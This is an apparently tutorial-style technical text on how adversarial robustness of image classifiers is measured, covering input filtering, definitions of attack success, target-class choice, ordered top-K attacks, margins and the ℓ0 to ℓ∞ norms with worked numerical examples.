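Keeping only correctly classified inputs makes models harder to compare, because different models get different pictures right. Shirian and colleagues started with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. ResNet-50 classified 766 of them correctly, and ViT-B/16, which has a different design called a vision transformer, classified 800 correctly. ResNet-50 therefore misclassified at least 34 and at most 234 of the transformer's 800 photographs. This matters little for their main result, which compares each attack with a restricted version of itself on the same model and pictures, but it would matter more if they were ranking the two networks by robustness.

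Testing each model on its own set of correctly classified pictures can reverse their ranking. Suppose one model gets 800 of 1,000 pictures right, with a mean untargeted distance of 0.50. A better model has the same distances on those 800 and also gets another 150 right, with a mean distance of 0.10. Its mean over all 950 is (800 × 0.50 + 150 × 0.10) / 950, or about 0.44, so it looks less robust than the first model although it does no worse on any picture.

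If the mean covers all 1,000 pictures and counts each initial error as a distance of zero, the weaker model scores 0.40 and the better one 0.415, which is the right order. The zeros therefore belong in an average meant to describe the whole model, though they distort one meant to describe only correct predictions.

A common remedy is to attack only pictures that all the models classify correctly. Zhang and Wu did this with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They found the ImageNet validation pictures that both networks classified correctly, then drew two from each of 500 randomly chosen classes, for 1,000 test pictures. This let them compare the two networks' distances on the same inputs.

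However, the shared set has its own bias toward relatively easy pictures, because it leaves out any picture that even one of the models misclassifies. Adding a weak model to the comparison therefore shrinks the set for every model. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) kept only the ImageNet validation pictures that seven networks all classified correctly, which left 19,025 pictures, about 38%. In the invented example above, the shared set would contain the 800 pictures on which the two models are equally robust, so the better model's advantage would disappear from the results.

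### Averages over successful attacks

Papers often also select examples after the attack, averaging distances over the successes alone because a failed attack produces no adversarial example to measure. Paniagua and colleagues report the norms of successful perturbations next to the success rate, and Shirian and colleagues take medians over successful examples.

Averaging perturbation size over only the successful attempts can favour a weak attack, since the pictures on which it succeeds tend to be the easy ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 pictures have a true targeted distance of 0.3 and the other 40 have one of 0.9. A perfect attack finds all of these distances, and its mean is 0.54. A poor attack fails on the 40 hard pictures and finds perturbations of size 0.4 on the easy ones, a third larger than necessary. Its mean is 0.4, which is lower than the perfect attack's even though it does worse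 on every picture.

In Zhang and Wu's results, the average norms for different attacks cover different pictures. When they chose the hardest target for each picture, a ten-step attack called PGD succeeded on 57.1% of the pictures, with a mean ℓ2 norm of 14.3. The fast gradient sign method never succeeded, so it has no mean norm. The Carlini-Wagner attack clearly did better than both, succeeding on at least 99.9% of the pictures with norms below 2. But when the norms are closer, a 40-point gap in success rate could easily decide which attack looks better.

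Two simple methods reduce the problem. The first is to treat each failure as an infinite distance and report the median, which stays finite as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. In the example, the median is 0.3 for the perfect attack and 0.4 for the poor one. The second is to compare the attacks only on pictures where both succeed, which gives means of 0.3 and 0.4. Shirian and colleagues do this when they compare how visible the changes are under different restrictions, and their results differ in the same direction as those over all successes. But these paired comparisons again leave out the hardest pictures, so we can use them to judge which attack finds smaller perturbations, but not how large the perturbations are for the whole test set.

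### How much the choice of pictures matters

Even correctly classified pictures differ a lot in how easy they are to attack. Most studies on ImageNet use only a sample because attacking all 50,000 validation pictures takes a lot of computation. Ozbulak and colleagues found that 1,000 seemed to be the most common sample size, and they wanted to know how much the results depend on which 1,000 pictures a researcher draws.

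They attacked all 19,025 pictures with three common methods, aiming each attack at a randomly chosen wrong label. They then tested whether an adversarial example computed on one of the seven networks also fooled the other six, which is called transfer. Any wrong label counted as a successful transfer. This gave 825,005 successful examples. They then drew 1,000 pictures at random, recorded the average results for each pair of networks, and repeated this 10,000 times.

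Across 10,000 draws, the lowest and highest results differed by up to 12.5% in transfer success, 1.01 in the mean ℓ2 norm and 0.03 (about 8 of the 255 brightness levels) in the mean change to the most altered pixel value. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that two studies could get conflicting results just because they sampled different images. That is possible, but the average draw closely matched the full set, and two studies that each draw one sample will usually differ by much less than these extremes.

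The distances also measure perturbations that fool a different network from the one they were computed on, whereas the standard definition uses the same network for both. Fooling a different network generally takes a larger change. The experiment shows that the choice of pictures can matter, but its figures don't carry over to the targeted distances of a single known model.

Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to pictures or changed their contrast, moving no pixel value by more than 0.15. Even without an attack, these changes altered the prediction of at least one network for 9,615 of the pictures, about half. Adversarial examples made from these 9,615 pictures also transferred much more often than those made from the rest.

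A picture tends to be easier to attack when the model considers its second label almost as likely as its first. The researchers measured this by dividing the second-highest softmax probability by the highest, a ratio that depends only on the gap between the two logits. Higher ratios tended to go with smaller perturbations, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.64 for the ℓ2 norm across the three attacks. These correlations are moderate, so the ratio only roughly predicts how hard a picture will be to attack and can't replace running the attack. Removing the pictures with the highest and lowest ratios reduced the spread in transfer success from 12.5% to 7.6%.

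This also suggests why filtering can make two models hard to compare. If one model gets a picture right and another gets it wrong, the first model's lead on that picture is probably small. Such pictures would lower the more accurate model's average distance, as in the invented example with 150 extra pictures.

Sampling error also affects the comparison of models A and B. Their success rates differ by 3 percentage points, but if the two sets of pictures were independent random samples, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 4 points. The ranking by success rate could therefore be due to chance, and the gap in robust accuracy is even smaller, at 0.9 points. Testing both models on the same pictures and publishing the list makes such comparisons more reliable, as does using a larger sample.

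### Three definitions of a successful perturbation

Using only correctly classified inputs also settles a question about how to define an adversarial example. Whether an altered picture x′ counts as adversarial depends on how the model's prediction for x′ compares with a reference label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three such labels in the literature. Each gives a different "adversarial risk", the share of inputs for which a successful x′ exists within the perturbation budget.

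| Definition | The prediction for x′ must differ from | Risk at zero budget for a model with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the prediction for x | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of x | 20% |
| Error region | the true label of x′ | 20% |

The definitions differ on misclassified inputs. Suppose again that the model labels a picture of a cat "dog". Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker has not yet succeeded and must find a perturbation that makes the model output something other than "dog". Even the right answer, "cat", would count. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the unaltered picture already counts as a success because "dog" is not its true label, and a perturbation that changes the output to "cat" would not count. The error-region definition gives the same results as the corrupted-instance definition as long as the altered picture still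 shows a cat.

Diochnos and colleagues place the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues under the prediction-change definition. Robust accuracy equals 1 minus the corrupted-instance risk, so it uses y, the label of the original input x, as does the condition t ≠ y. This is convenient because a dataset records that label, whereas the error-region definition would need a label for the altered picture, which the dataset doesn't have.

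When x is correctly classified, its prediction matches its true label, an assumption Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions then agree exactly. For the error-region definition to agree as well, a small perturbation must not change the true label, an assumption they call truth proximity. Filtering out misclassified pictures can't establish whether truth proximity holds for the rest.

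They show how much this second assumption matters using a problem whose inputs are strings of zeros and ones. The correct answer is "yes" if certain positions all contain a 1, and the classifier has learned a rule of the same form, but possibly with the wrong positions. The size of a perturbation is the number of positions it changes. Suppose the true rule requires 1s in five positions, and the classifier requires 1s in those five and 95 others. On random strings the classifier is right about 97% of the time, because it almost always outputs "no" and the correct answer is "yes" for only one string in 32.

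By their formula, changing the classifier's prediction takes about 50 flips on average, since around half of the 100 positions contain a zero. By the error-region definition, the average is at most six, because setting the five positions of the true rule to 1 changes the right answer to "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". Nearly every input here is classified correctly at the start, yet the two averages differ by a factor of at least eight because the flips change the right answer. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x′.

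The definitions also differ for a perfect classifier. It makes no errors, so no perturbation can push an input into the error region, and the error-region risk is zero at every budget. Under the other two definitions, the risk can still be high, because a changed prediction counts as a failure even when the right answer has changed too.

### Perturbations that correct mistakes

Filtering out misclassified inputs also excludes an attack that only works on them. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes hypocritical examples, which are pictures that a model would get wrong but classifies correctly after a small perturbation. Finding one is the targeted problem with t = y, which is not trivial when the model gets the original picture wrong.

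Altering an input to correct a model's mistake is usually harmless when the model is in use, but Tao and colleagues are concerned with the test a model must pass before then. If someone can slightly alter the test pictures, a bad model may appear to meet the required standard and then fail on ordinary pictures. Their example is self-driving cars that must pass a test on a fixed route, where an attacker disguised as a road cleaner could alter the signs beforehand.

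In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A normally trained network had an accuracy of 94.4% on unaltered test pictures and 100% on the altered ones. Another network of the same design, trained on pictures with random labels, had an accuracy of 9.8%, about what guessing would give. The perturbations raised this to 100% as well.

The same happened on larger label sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they raised the accuracy of a normally trained network from 64.03% to 100%. Even a simple untrained network with random weights went from 8.56% to 99.56% on CIFAR-10, though two more complex untrained networks reached only 57.25% and 40.64%.

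These results show that an accuracy figure means little unless the tester can be sure the pictures are unaltered. They also show that the standard restriction to correctly classified inputs leaves out part of a model's sensitivity to small changes. For the network trained on random labels, a robustness test with this restriction would include only about a tenth of the pictures, and none of the misclassified ones that account for its jump in accuracy from 9.8% to 100%.

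Tao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures to make it harder to fool. This reduced the problem, but perturbations that corrected a mistake still succeeded much more often than ordinary targeted attacks on these models. This is probably because a reasonably good model that makes a mistake often scores the true label only slightly below the wrong one, so the attacker has only a small gap to close.

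## The top-1 constraint and the choice of target class

The definition allows any wrong label as the target t, and some wrong labels are much closer to a picture than others. In the two-pixel example, label c was 0.282 away and label t was 0.437 away. An ImageNet picture has 999 wrong labels, so a reported distance depends heavily on how the researchers chose the target.

### Rules for choosing the target

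Carlini and Wagner report results under three rules:

- **Best case:** attack every wrong label and report the easiest one.
- **Average case:** draw one wrong label at random, with equal chances for all.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong label and report the hardest one.

"Best" here means best for the attacker. Trying all 999 wrong labels takes a lot of computation, so on ImageNet they drew 100 random targets per picture. The easiest of 100 random labels is, on average, about the tenth easiest of the 999. Sampling therefore somewhat overestimates the best-case perturbation size and somewhat underestimates the worst-case size.

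A rule that needs less computation picks the least-likely label, which Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, define as the label with the lowest score on the original picture. Finding it takes one run of the network and no attack.

The least-likely label is not necessarily the hardest target, because the distance to a label also depends on how quickly the gap in scores closes as the pixels change. A label with a gap of 3 that closes at a rate of 10 per unit of distance is 0.3 away. A label with a gap of 2 that closes at a rate of 4 is 0.5 away, even though its score started higher. *JMA* (2024) bases an attack on this distinction. Among the scores that would make the target label win, the attack looks for those that the smallest change in the pixels can produce, which are usually not the ones closest to the original scores.

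With their ℓ2 attack, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every picture under every rule, with these mean norms:

| Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

On ImageNet, the hardest targets need a change about seven times as large as the easiest, compared with twice as large on MNIST. ImageNet's larger number of labels should widen the gap, though the networks differ too. The ImageNet row is slightly ambiguous because the paper's table labels the outer columns "untargeted" and "least likely", while the text describes the best and worst of 100 sampled targets. The CIFAR-10 best-case mean probably includes zero distances for the fifth of the pictures that the network misclassified, and would be about 0.21 without them.

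### How much the target matters on ResNet-50

Zhang and Wu used the same three rules on their 1,000 ImageNet pictures, all of which both of their test networks classify correctly. They ran the attack of Carlini and Wagner with nine values of the weight λ per picture, and with either 30 or 1,000 optimisation steps for each value. The mean ℓ2 norms on ResNet-50 were:

| Steps per weight | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
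|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.777 | 1.273 | 1.987 |
| 1,000 | 0.408 | 0.516 | 0.635 |

The attack always succeeded with 1,000 steps and almost always with 30. The longer search reduced the worst-case norm by a factor of 3.1 but the best-case norm by a factor of only 1.9. Much of the difference between easy and hard targets in the first row therefore came from stopping the search early.

In the second row, "best" and "worst" probably mean the easiest and hardest of five random labels, so the true spread is probably wider than the row suggests. The paper describes the best case as a test against all wrong labels, but its results don't fit that. When Zhang and Wu attacked only the five labels most similar in meaning to the true one, the best case was 0.34. The minimum over all 999 wrong labels can't be larger than the minimum over five of them, yet the table gives 0.408. Their average-case success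 rates also come in steps of 0.02 percentage points, as they would with five targets for each of 1,000 pictures.

They compared class names using word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. They then attacked the five most similar and the five least similar labels, and concluded that dissimilar targets are harder. With 30 steps, the average norm is 0.89 for similar targets and 1.51 for dissimilar ones. With 1,000 steps, the averages are 0.48 and 0.54, and the order reverses in the worst case, at 0.68 for similar targets and 0.65 for dissimilar ones. Small perturbations toward dissimilar labels seem to take more steps to find, but they end up only slightly larger on average.

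The network's scores seem to be a better guide than word similarity. In a harder test, where five chosen labels had to rank as the top five in a set order, the mean norm was 0.75 for the five highest-scoring wrong labels and 2.25 for the five lowest-scoring ones. When labels were chosen by word similarity, it was 1.43 for the most similar and 2.15 for the least similar. This is plausible, since the constraint concerns scores, and a class name is only indirect evidence of how a network will score a picture. But Zhang and Wu compared high-scoring and low-scoring targets only in this five-label test, so the difference may be smaller for a single target.

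### What a success rate of 100% means

A targeted success rate is hard to interpret without the rule for choosing t. With the same ResNet-50 network, pictures and perturbation limit, the ten-step PGD attack succeeded on 99.6% of the pictures in the best case, 88.1% in the average case and 57.1% in the worst case.

The rule also determines what a 100% success rate means. In the best case, the attack can reach at least one wrong label for every picture, while in the worst case it can reach every label the researchers tried. If each ImageNet picture had exactly one reachable label within some budget, a perfect attack would score 100% in the best case, 0.1% in the average case and 0% in the worst case.

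A 100% success rate is even less informative for a minimum-norm attack, which has no limit on perturbation size. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful however much it changes the image. Some large change nearly always works, so their success rate mainly shows that the search didn't fail. Most of the information about robustness is in the norms of the perturbations.

Targeted runs are also useful in untargeted evaluations, because an untargeted search tends to move toward one nearby boundary and can miss a closer one elsewhere. Scionis and colleagues aim their targeted runs at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original picture. These nine are all the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% on ImageNet.

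Their algorithm divides a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network) among different attacks according to how much each one improves the overall result. With 12,000 queries, it gave targeted runs 39% of them under the ℓ2 norm, 43% under a norm that counts how many values changed, and less than 1% under one that measures only the largest change. With 4,000 queries, it gave targeted runs none under any norm.

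### Where the true label ends up

The top-1 constraint compares the target with the highest-scoring other label and ignores the order of the rest. At the smallest perturbation, the target ties with some other label. This is often the true label, which had the highest score at the start, but it can be another one, like c in the two-pixel example.

Zhang and Wu checked where the true label ended up after different attacks on ResNet-50. The last three attacks in the table are untargeted. MI-FGSM is a ten-step version of the fast gradient sign method that carries momentum from one step to the next.

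| Attack | True label still in top five | Average rank of true label |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 1,000 steps | 87.0% | 2.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 37.8% | 44.2 |
| PGD | 6.7% | 306.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 1.9% | 404.4 |

In the average of 2.6, the top label appears to have rank 0. If it had rank 1, the average would be above 3, because the true label was outside the top three for 28.1% of the pictures and outside the top ten for 3.9%. Counting from 1, the average is therefore about 3.6.

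The stronger Carlini-Wagner setting leaves the true label higher because it is better at minimising the norm, and pushing the true label further down would enlarge the perturbation without helping to satisfy the constraint. The untargeted attacks make much larger changes, with mean ℓ2 norms between 14 and 24 in the paper's other tests, compared with about 0.5 for Carlini-Wagner. Size only partly explains the true label's rank, since the fast gradient sign method makes the largest changes but leaves the true label in the top five far more often than PGD does. PGD and MI-FGSM recompute the gradient at each of their ten steps, so they can keep lowering the true label's probability.

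This matters for any system that uses more than the top label. A photo app that shows its five best guesses would still include the correct label for 87% of these adversarial pictures, even though the attack's success rate is 100%.

Zhang and colleagues describe success rates that take this into account. For a chosen k, an untargeted attack succeeds if the true label drops out of the top k, and a targeted attack succeeds if the target gets into the top k. Raising k therefore makes untargeted attacks harder and targeted attacks easier. They suggest reporting the rank of the true label or target itself, because it shows, for every k, whether the attack succeeded.

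### Requiring a margin

An attacker who wants more than a bare win can require the target to lead by a margin κ (kappa):

zₜ(x + δ) − max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x + δ) ≥ κ.

Setting κ = 0 gives the original constraint. Because softmax probabilities depend on the gaps between logits, a margin of κ makes the target at least e^κ times as probable as any other label, or about 148 times for κ = 5.

The margin κ makes the smallest perturbation larger. In the two-pixel example, c is the rival class that determines the distance, and its lead over t falls by 1.281 per unit of distance in the best direction. The smallest distance is therefore (0.56 + κ) / 1.281, until κ is large enough for the box constraint to take effect.

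| Required margin κ | Targeted distance | Softmax probability of t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.437 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.063 | 0.63 |

At κ = 0.8 the picture is (0, 1), a corner of the box, and no valid picture gives t a larger lead. An attacker may therefore be able to make a target the top class but not by a required margin.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured norms, but used larger values to make adversarial examples that also fool a second network. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Their graph of this share against κ omits the norm, so it doesn't show how much larger the perturbations had to be.

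Margins are hard to compare between networks because logits have no fixed scale. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to attack, is an extreme example. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, so a margin of 20 would be enormous for the first and modest for the second. When they transferred examples from an ordinary network to a distilled one, they needed κ = 40 to reach 100% success.

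A margin doesn't keep the true label out of the top five either. It puts every other class at least κ below the target, but the true label can still come second.

### Ordered top-K attacks

To control more of the ranking, Zhang and Wu let the attacker choose an ordered list of K labels, t₁ to t_K, which excludes the true label. The adversarial example must produce these labels as its top K predictions in the given order. If z(i) stands for the logit of label i at x + δ, the constraints are

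z(t₁) > z(t₂) > … > z(t_K) > z(j) for every label j outside the list.

The attacker still minimises the norm of δ and keeps the image inside the box. In the top-1 problem, K = 1, so the list has no internal order to enforce and the only remaining constraint is z(t₁) > z(j) for every other label j. On ImageNet, the number of inequalities is 999 for any K, because K − 1 order the list and 1,000 − K keep the other labels below it.

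A longer list cannot reduce the distance, because any picture that satisfies it also satisfies the top-1 constraint for t₁. In the two-pixel example, making c the top label takes a perturbation of 0.282, which leaves the true label y tied for first. If the attacker wants c first and t second, y has to fall to third. The nearest such picture is (0.55, 0.55), at a distance of 0.354, about a quarter farther. Reversing the order, so that t is first and c second, increases the distance to 0.437.

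The increase is larger on real networks. With five random targets in a random order, Zhang and Wu's adapted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack produced perturbations with a mean ℓ2 norm of 2.16 on ResNet-50, about four times the 0.516 for one random target. Their own method, which steers the network towards a complete set of desired probabilities, averaged 1.35 for five targets. Both attacks always succeeded with 1,000 steps per weight, so more than a third of the adapted attack's norm was unnecessary. With 30 steps, the adapted attack succeeded 29.3% of the time and the new method 80.7%.

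Paniagua and colleagues give a hypothetical example of why an attacker might care about the order of the predicted classes. A program sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk, and an attacker wants to delay treatment for a patient at very high risk. A ranking of "moderate, low, minimal" looks coherent, whereas "low, very high, minimal" might make a doctor suspicious. If the program showed only its top label, the attacker would have no reason to control the order of the rest.

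Their 2023 method, QuadAttacK, raised the largest K that attacks could handle from 10 to 20, using at most 60 steps. They report that Zhang and Wu's earlier method often failed completely above K = 10. QuadAttacK finds inputs to the network's last layer that satisfy the ordering constraints, then looks for a change in the pixels that produces those inputs. They tested it on two conventional image networks and two vision transformers.

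Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) introduce a newer method, RisingAttacK, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. They note that QuadAttacK becomes much less effective above K = 20 with few steps, and that the smallest change in the network's internal numbers is not always the smallest change in the picture. RisingAttacK works directly on the pixels, using a linear approximation of the logits that it updates at each step. They tested lists of up to 30 labels on four ImageNet networks and report better results than QuadAttacK throughout. However, their measure, introduced in the same paper, combines success rate and norm, so a better score does not by itself show that the perturbations are smaller.

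### When the labels are text prompts

All of this assumes a fixed list of labels with a fixed logit function for each, but some newer classifiers have neither. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, can classify pictures into categories that the user names when running it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes how these names are usually put in a template such as "a photo of a dog". The model compares the picture with each text, and the best match is the top-1 prediction.

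The top-1 prediction therefore depends on which candidates the user lists. Each extra candidate adds an inequality that the target must satisfy, so it can increase the targeted distance but never reduce it. Removing label c from the two-pixel example would lower the distance for t from 0.437 to 0.354, because t would then have to outscore only y. The attacker also can't make the classifier output "airliner" if the user hasn't listed it.

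The wording can also change the targeted distance and which pictures the model classifies correctly. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) describes a recent practice of replacing the template with several descriptions of each class, written by a language model, and averaging their numerical representations. This changes the score for each class even though the class names and the image part of the model stay the same. Two studies of the same CLIP model on the same pictures are therefore comparable only if they use the same candidates and wording.

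An attacker might alter the text instead of the picture. The standard definition doesn't cover this because δ changes only pixels. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) measures robustness to text changes separately from robustness to image changes. A small edit can completely change what a text means, as when one character turns "bear" into "beer" in a caption given to an image generator. A picture of beer is then the correct output, so it doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

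## What the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms measure

Most of the distances so far have been Euclidean. A different norm gives a different distance, and usually a different smallest perturbation as well. Research on image classifiers uses four measures of size:

| Measure | Value for a perturbation δ | Changes that it makes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | How many entries of δ are not zero | A few changes of any size |
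| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | A small total change, concentrated or spread out |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | Many small changes |
| ℓ∞ | Largest absolute change | The same small change to every value |

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms come from a single formula, ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives ℓ1 or ℓ2. As p grows without limit, the largest |δᵢ| dominates the sum, which gives ℓ∞.

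Suppose an attacker can either change one pixel value by 1 or change 100 values by 0.01 each. The ℓ1 norm is 1 in both cases. Spreading the change out lowers the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.1 and the ℓ∞ norm from 1 to 0.01, but it raises ℓ0 from 1 to 100.

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm, but doubling δ doesn't change its number of non-zero entries. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani et al., 2024) calls it a "(pseudo) norm" and notes that minimising it is NP-hard. Gradients don't help directly either, because slightly adjusting a value that has already changed doesn't change the count.

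Papers also disagree about what the ℓ0 norm should count. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes. Cinà and colleagues count each colour value separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can change instead of 1,024 pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues for limiting the number of pixels if the aim is to keep the change hard to see. The choice can change which of two perturbations is smaller. For example, changing all three colour values in ten pixels counts as 10 by pixel but 30 by colour value, while changing one colour value in each of twelve pixels counts as 12 either way.

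### Two changes with similar ℓ2 norms

Take a 224 × 224 colour picture, with its 150,528 values, and compare a shift of every value by one brightness level with a single black pixel turned white:

| | Every value shifted by 1/255 | One pixel flipped in all three channels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (values) | 150,528 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | 590 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0039 | 1 |

The uniform shift and the flipped pixel differ by only 14% in ℓ2 norm, although the shift is as faint and widespread as an 8-bit picture allows and the flip is as extreme and local as possible. The flipped pixel is 255 times larger in ℓ∞ norm, while the uniform shift is almost 200 times larger in ℓ1 norm.

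The norms can't drift apart without limit. For any δ with n entries,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n ‖δ‖∞.

The first two inequalities become equalities when only one value changes, and the last two when every value changes by the same amount. For the picture above, √n is about 388, which matches the ratio of 590 to 1.52. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 12.2 on this picture, but only 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture.

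The ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm measures how widely a perturbation is spread. The square of this ratio, which Shirian and colleagues call the effective support, is 150,528 for the uniform shift and 3 for the flipped pixel. Unlike ℓ0, it is little affected by tiny changes alongside larger ones. If one value changes by 1 and a hundred others by 0.01, ℓ0 is 101 but the effective support is about 4.

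### Resolutions, pixel scales and averages

An ImageNet picture of this size has exactly 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. The same one-level shift thus has an ℓ1 norm 49 times as large and an ℓ2 norm 7 times as large, while the ℓ∞ norm stays the same. To allow for this, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, propose scaling the budget as

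εₚ = ε∞ · n^(1/p),

where ε∞ is a fixed change per value. They show that this also keeps the average ratio between the picture's ℓ2 norm and the perturbation's the same across resolutions.

Dividing the ℓ2 norm by √n suits perturbations that cover the whole picture. But a single flipped pixel has an ℓ2 norm of 1.73 at any resolution, so the division would make it look smaller in a larger picture just because more pixels are unchanged.

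Papers also use different units. The one-level shift has an ℓ2 norm of 1.52 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 388 when they run from 0 to 255. For MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues used the root-mean-square, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by √n. For the one-level shift, it is 0.0039 on the first scale and 1 on the second. The names of the measures can be misleading, since Carlini and Wagner describe their ℓ2 distance as "root-mean-square" although their formula doesn't divide by n.

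The choice between the total ℓ2 norm and the root-mean-square change per value can greatly affect comparisons, even within one paper. For random targets, Carlini and Wagner's mean ℓ2 norm was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, a ratio of about 5. The corresponding root-mean-square changes per value are about 16 and 1.5 brightness levels, a ratio of nearly 11. Both ratios are correct, but comparing one dataset's norm with the other's root-mean-square change would be meaningless.

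### The distance to a flat boundary

For a linear classifier, the attacker has to change the difference between two logits by a fixed amount b. If a is the gradient of that difference, the condition for reaching the boundary is a·δ = b, where a·δ means a₁δ₁ + … + aₙδₙ. The ℓp distance to the boundary is

|b| / ‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm in the denominator is called the dual norm. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the formula for every p from 1 to ∞.

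To see where it comes from, suppose the attacker has a budget of ε and wants the largest possible a·δ:

- Under ℓ∞, every value can move by ε. The best choice moves each one in the direction that helps, which gives ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), or ε‖a‖₁.
- Under ℓ1, the values share the budget, so all of it should go to the value with the largest |aᵢ|. This gives ε‖a‖∞.
- Under ℓ2, the best perturbation is proportional to a and gives ε‖a‖₂.

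The distance is |b| divided by the effect per unit of budget. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) uses a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis that also gives the perturbation, in which value i moves by an amount proportional to |aᵢ|^(q−1). At q = 1, all values with a non-zero derivative move equally. As q grows, the perturbation concentrates on the value with the largest derivative.

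In the two-pixel example from earlier, the picture is (0.8, 0.3) and the attacker wants label t. The relevant condition is that t's score must at least equal c's, which gives a = (1, −0.8) and b = −0.56. The dual norm of a is 1.8 for an ℓ∞ attack, 1.281 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1.

| Norm to minimise | Smallest perturbation | New picture | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.311, +0.311) | (0.489, 0.611) | 0.622 | 0.440 | **0.311** |
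| ℓ2 | (−0.341, +0.273) | (0.459, 0.573) | 0.615 | **0.437** | 0.341 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.560, 0) | (0.240, 0.300) | **0.560** | 0.560 | 0.560 |

All three new pictures lie inside the box and give t the same score as c and a higher score than y. Each has the smallest perturbation under its own norm but not under either of the other two.

The ℓ0 distance is 1 because changing the first pixel alone is enough. Lowering that pixel to any value from 0 to 0.24 works, so ℓ0 doesn't determine how far to change it. Raising only the second pixel also works if ties count, but it has to reach 1. The ℓ0 problem therefore has infinitely many solutions here, with ℓ1 norms from 0.56 to 0.8.

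The formula leaves out the box constraint, which didn't matter with two pixels but can matter a great deal in a large picture. Suppose again that a logit has 150,528 derivatives, each 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker needs to raise it by 5.9. The ℓ1 distance is 590. Each pixel value can move by at most 1, so even the most concentrated change has to alter at least 590 values, and more if some have less than the full range left. Because the derivatives are all the same size, concentrating the change gives the same ℓ1 norm as the uniform one-level shift.

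Neural networks aren't linear, but the formula still gives a local estimate of the distance to the boundary. The attack of Pintor and colleagues computes this estimate by dividing the remaining gap by the dual norm of the gap's gradient, and repeats this until it finds its first adversarial example. The same algorithm works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and it has a version for ℓ0.

Dual norms also explain why converting units doesn't make networks with different input sizes fully comparable. If the derivatives have a typical size g, an attack with the budget εₚ above changes the output by about ε∞ · n^(1/p) · n^(1/q) · g. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, this equals ε∞ · n · g whichever norm the attacker uses. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, in many standard architectures before training, typical derivatives shrink only as 1/√n, so the effect of a fixed ε∞ grows as √n. In their experiments the growth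 persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

### Which perturbations the norms give on real networks

Franceschi and colleagues show perturbations for several values of p on VGG-19, an ImageNet network. As the linear formula predicts, the perturbations spread over all pixels as p becomes large and concentrate on a few pixels as p approaches 1.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) ran untargeted attacks with p between 1 and 2 on nine network designs and four datasets. For each combination, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value, which made the attacks about equally effective. They then measured each perturbation's sparsity and smoothness (how little it varies between neighbouring pixels). One of their two sparsity measures depends only on the ratio of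 the perturbation's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm and the number of values it contains.

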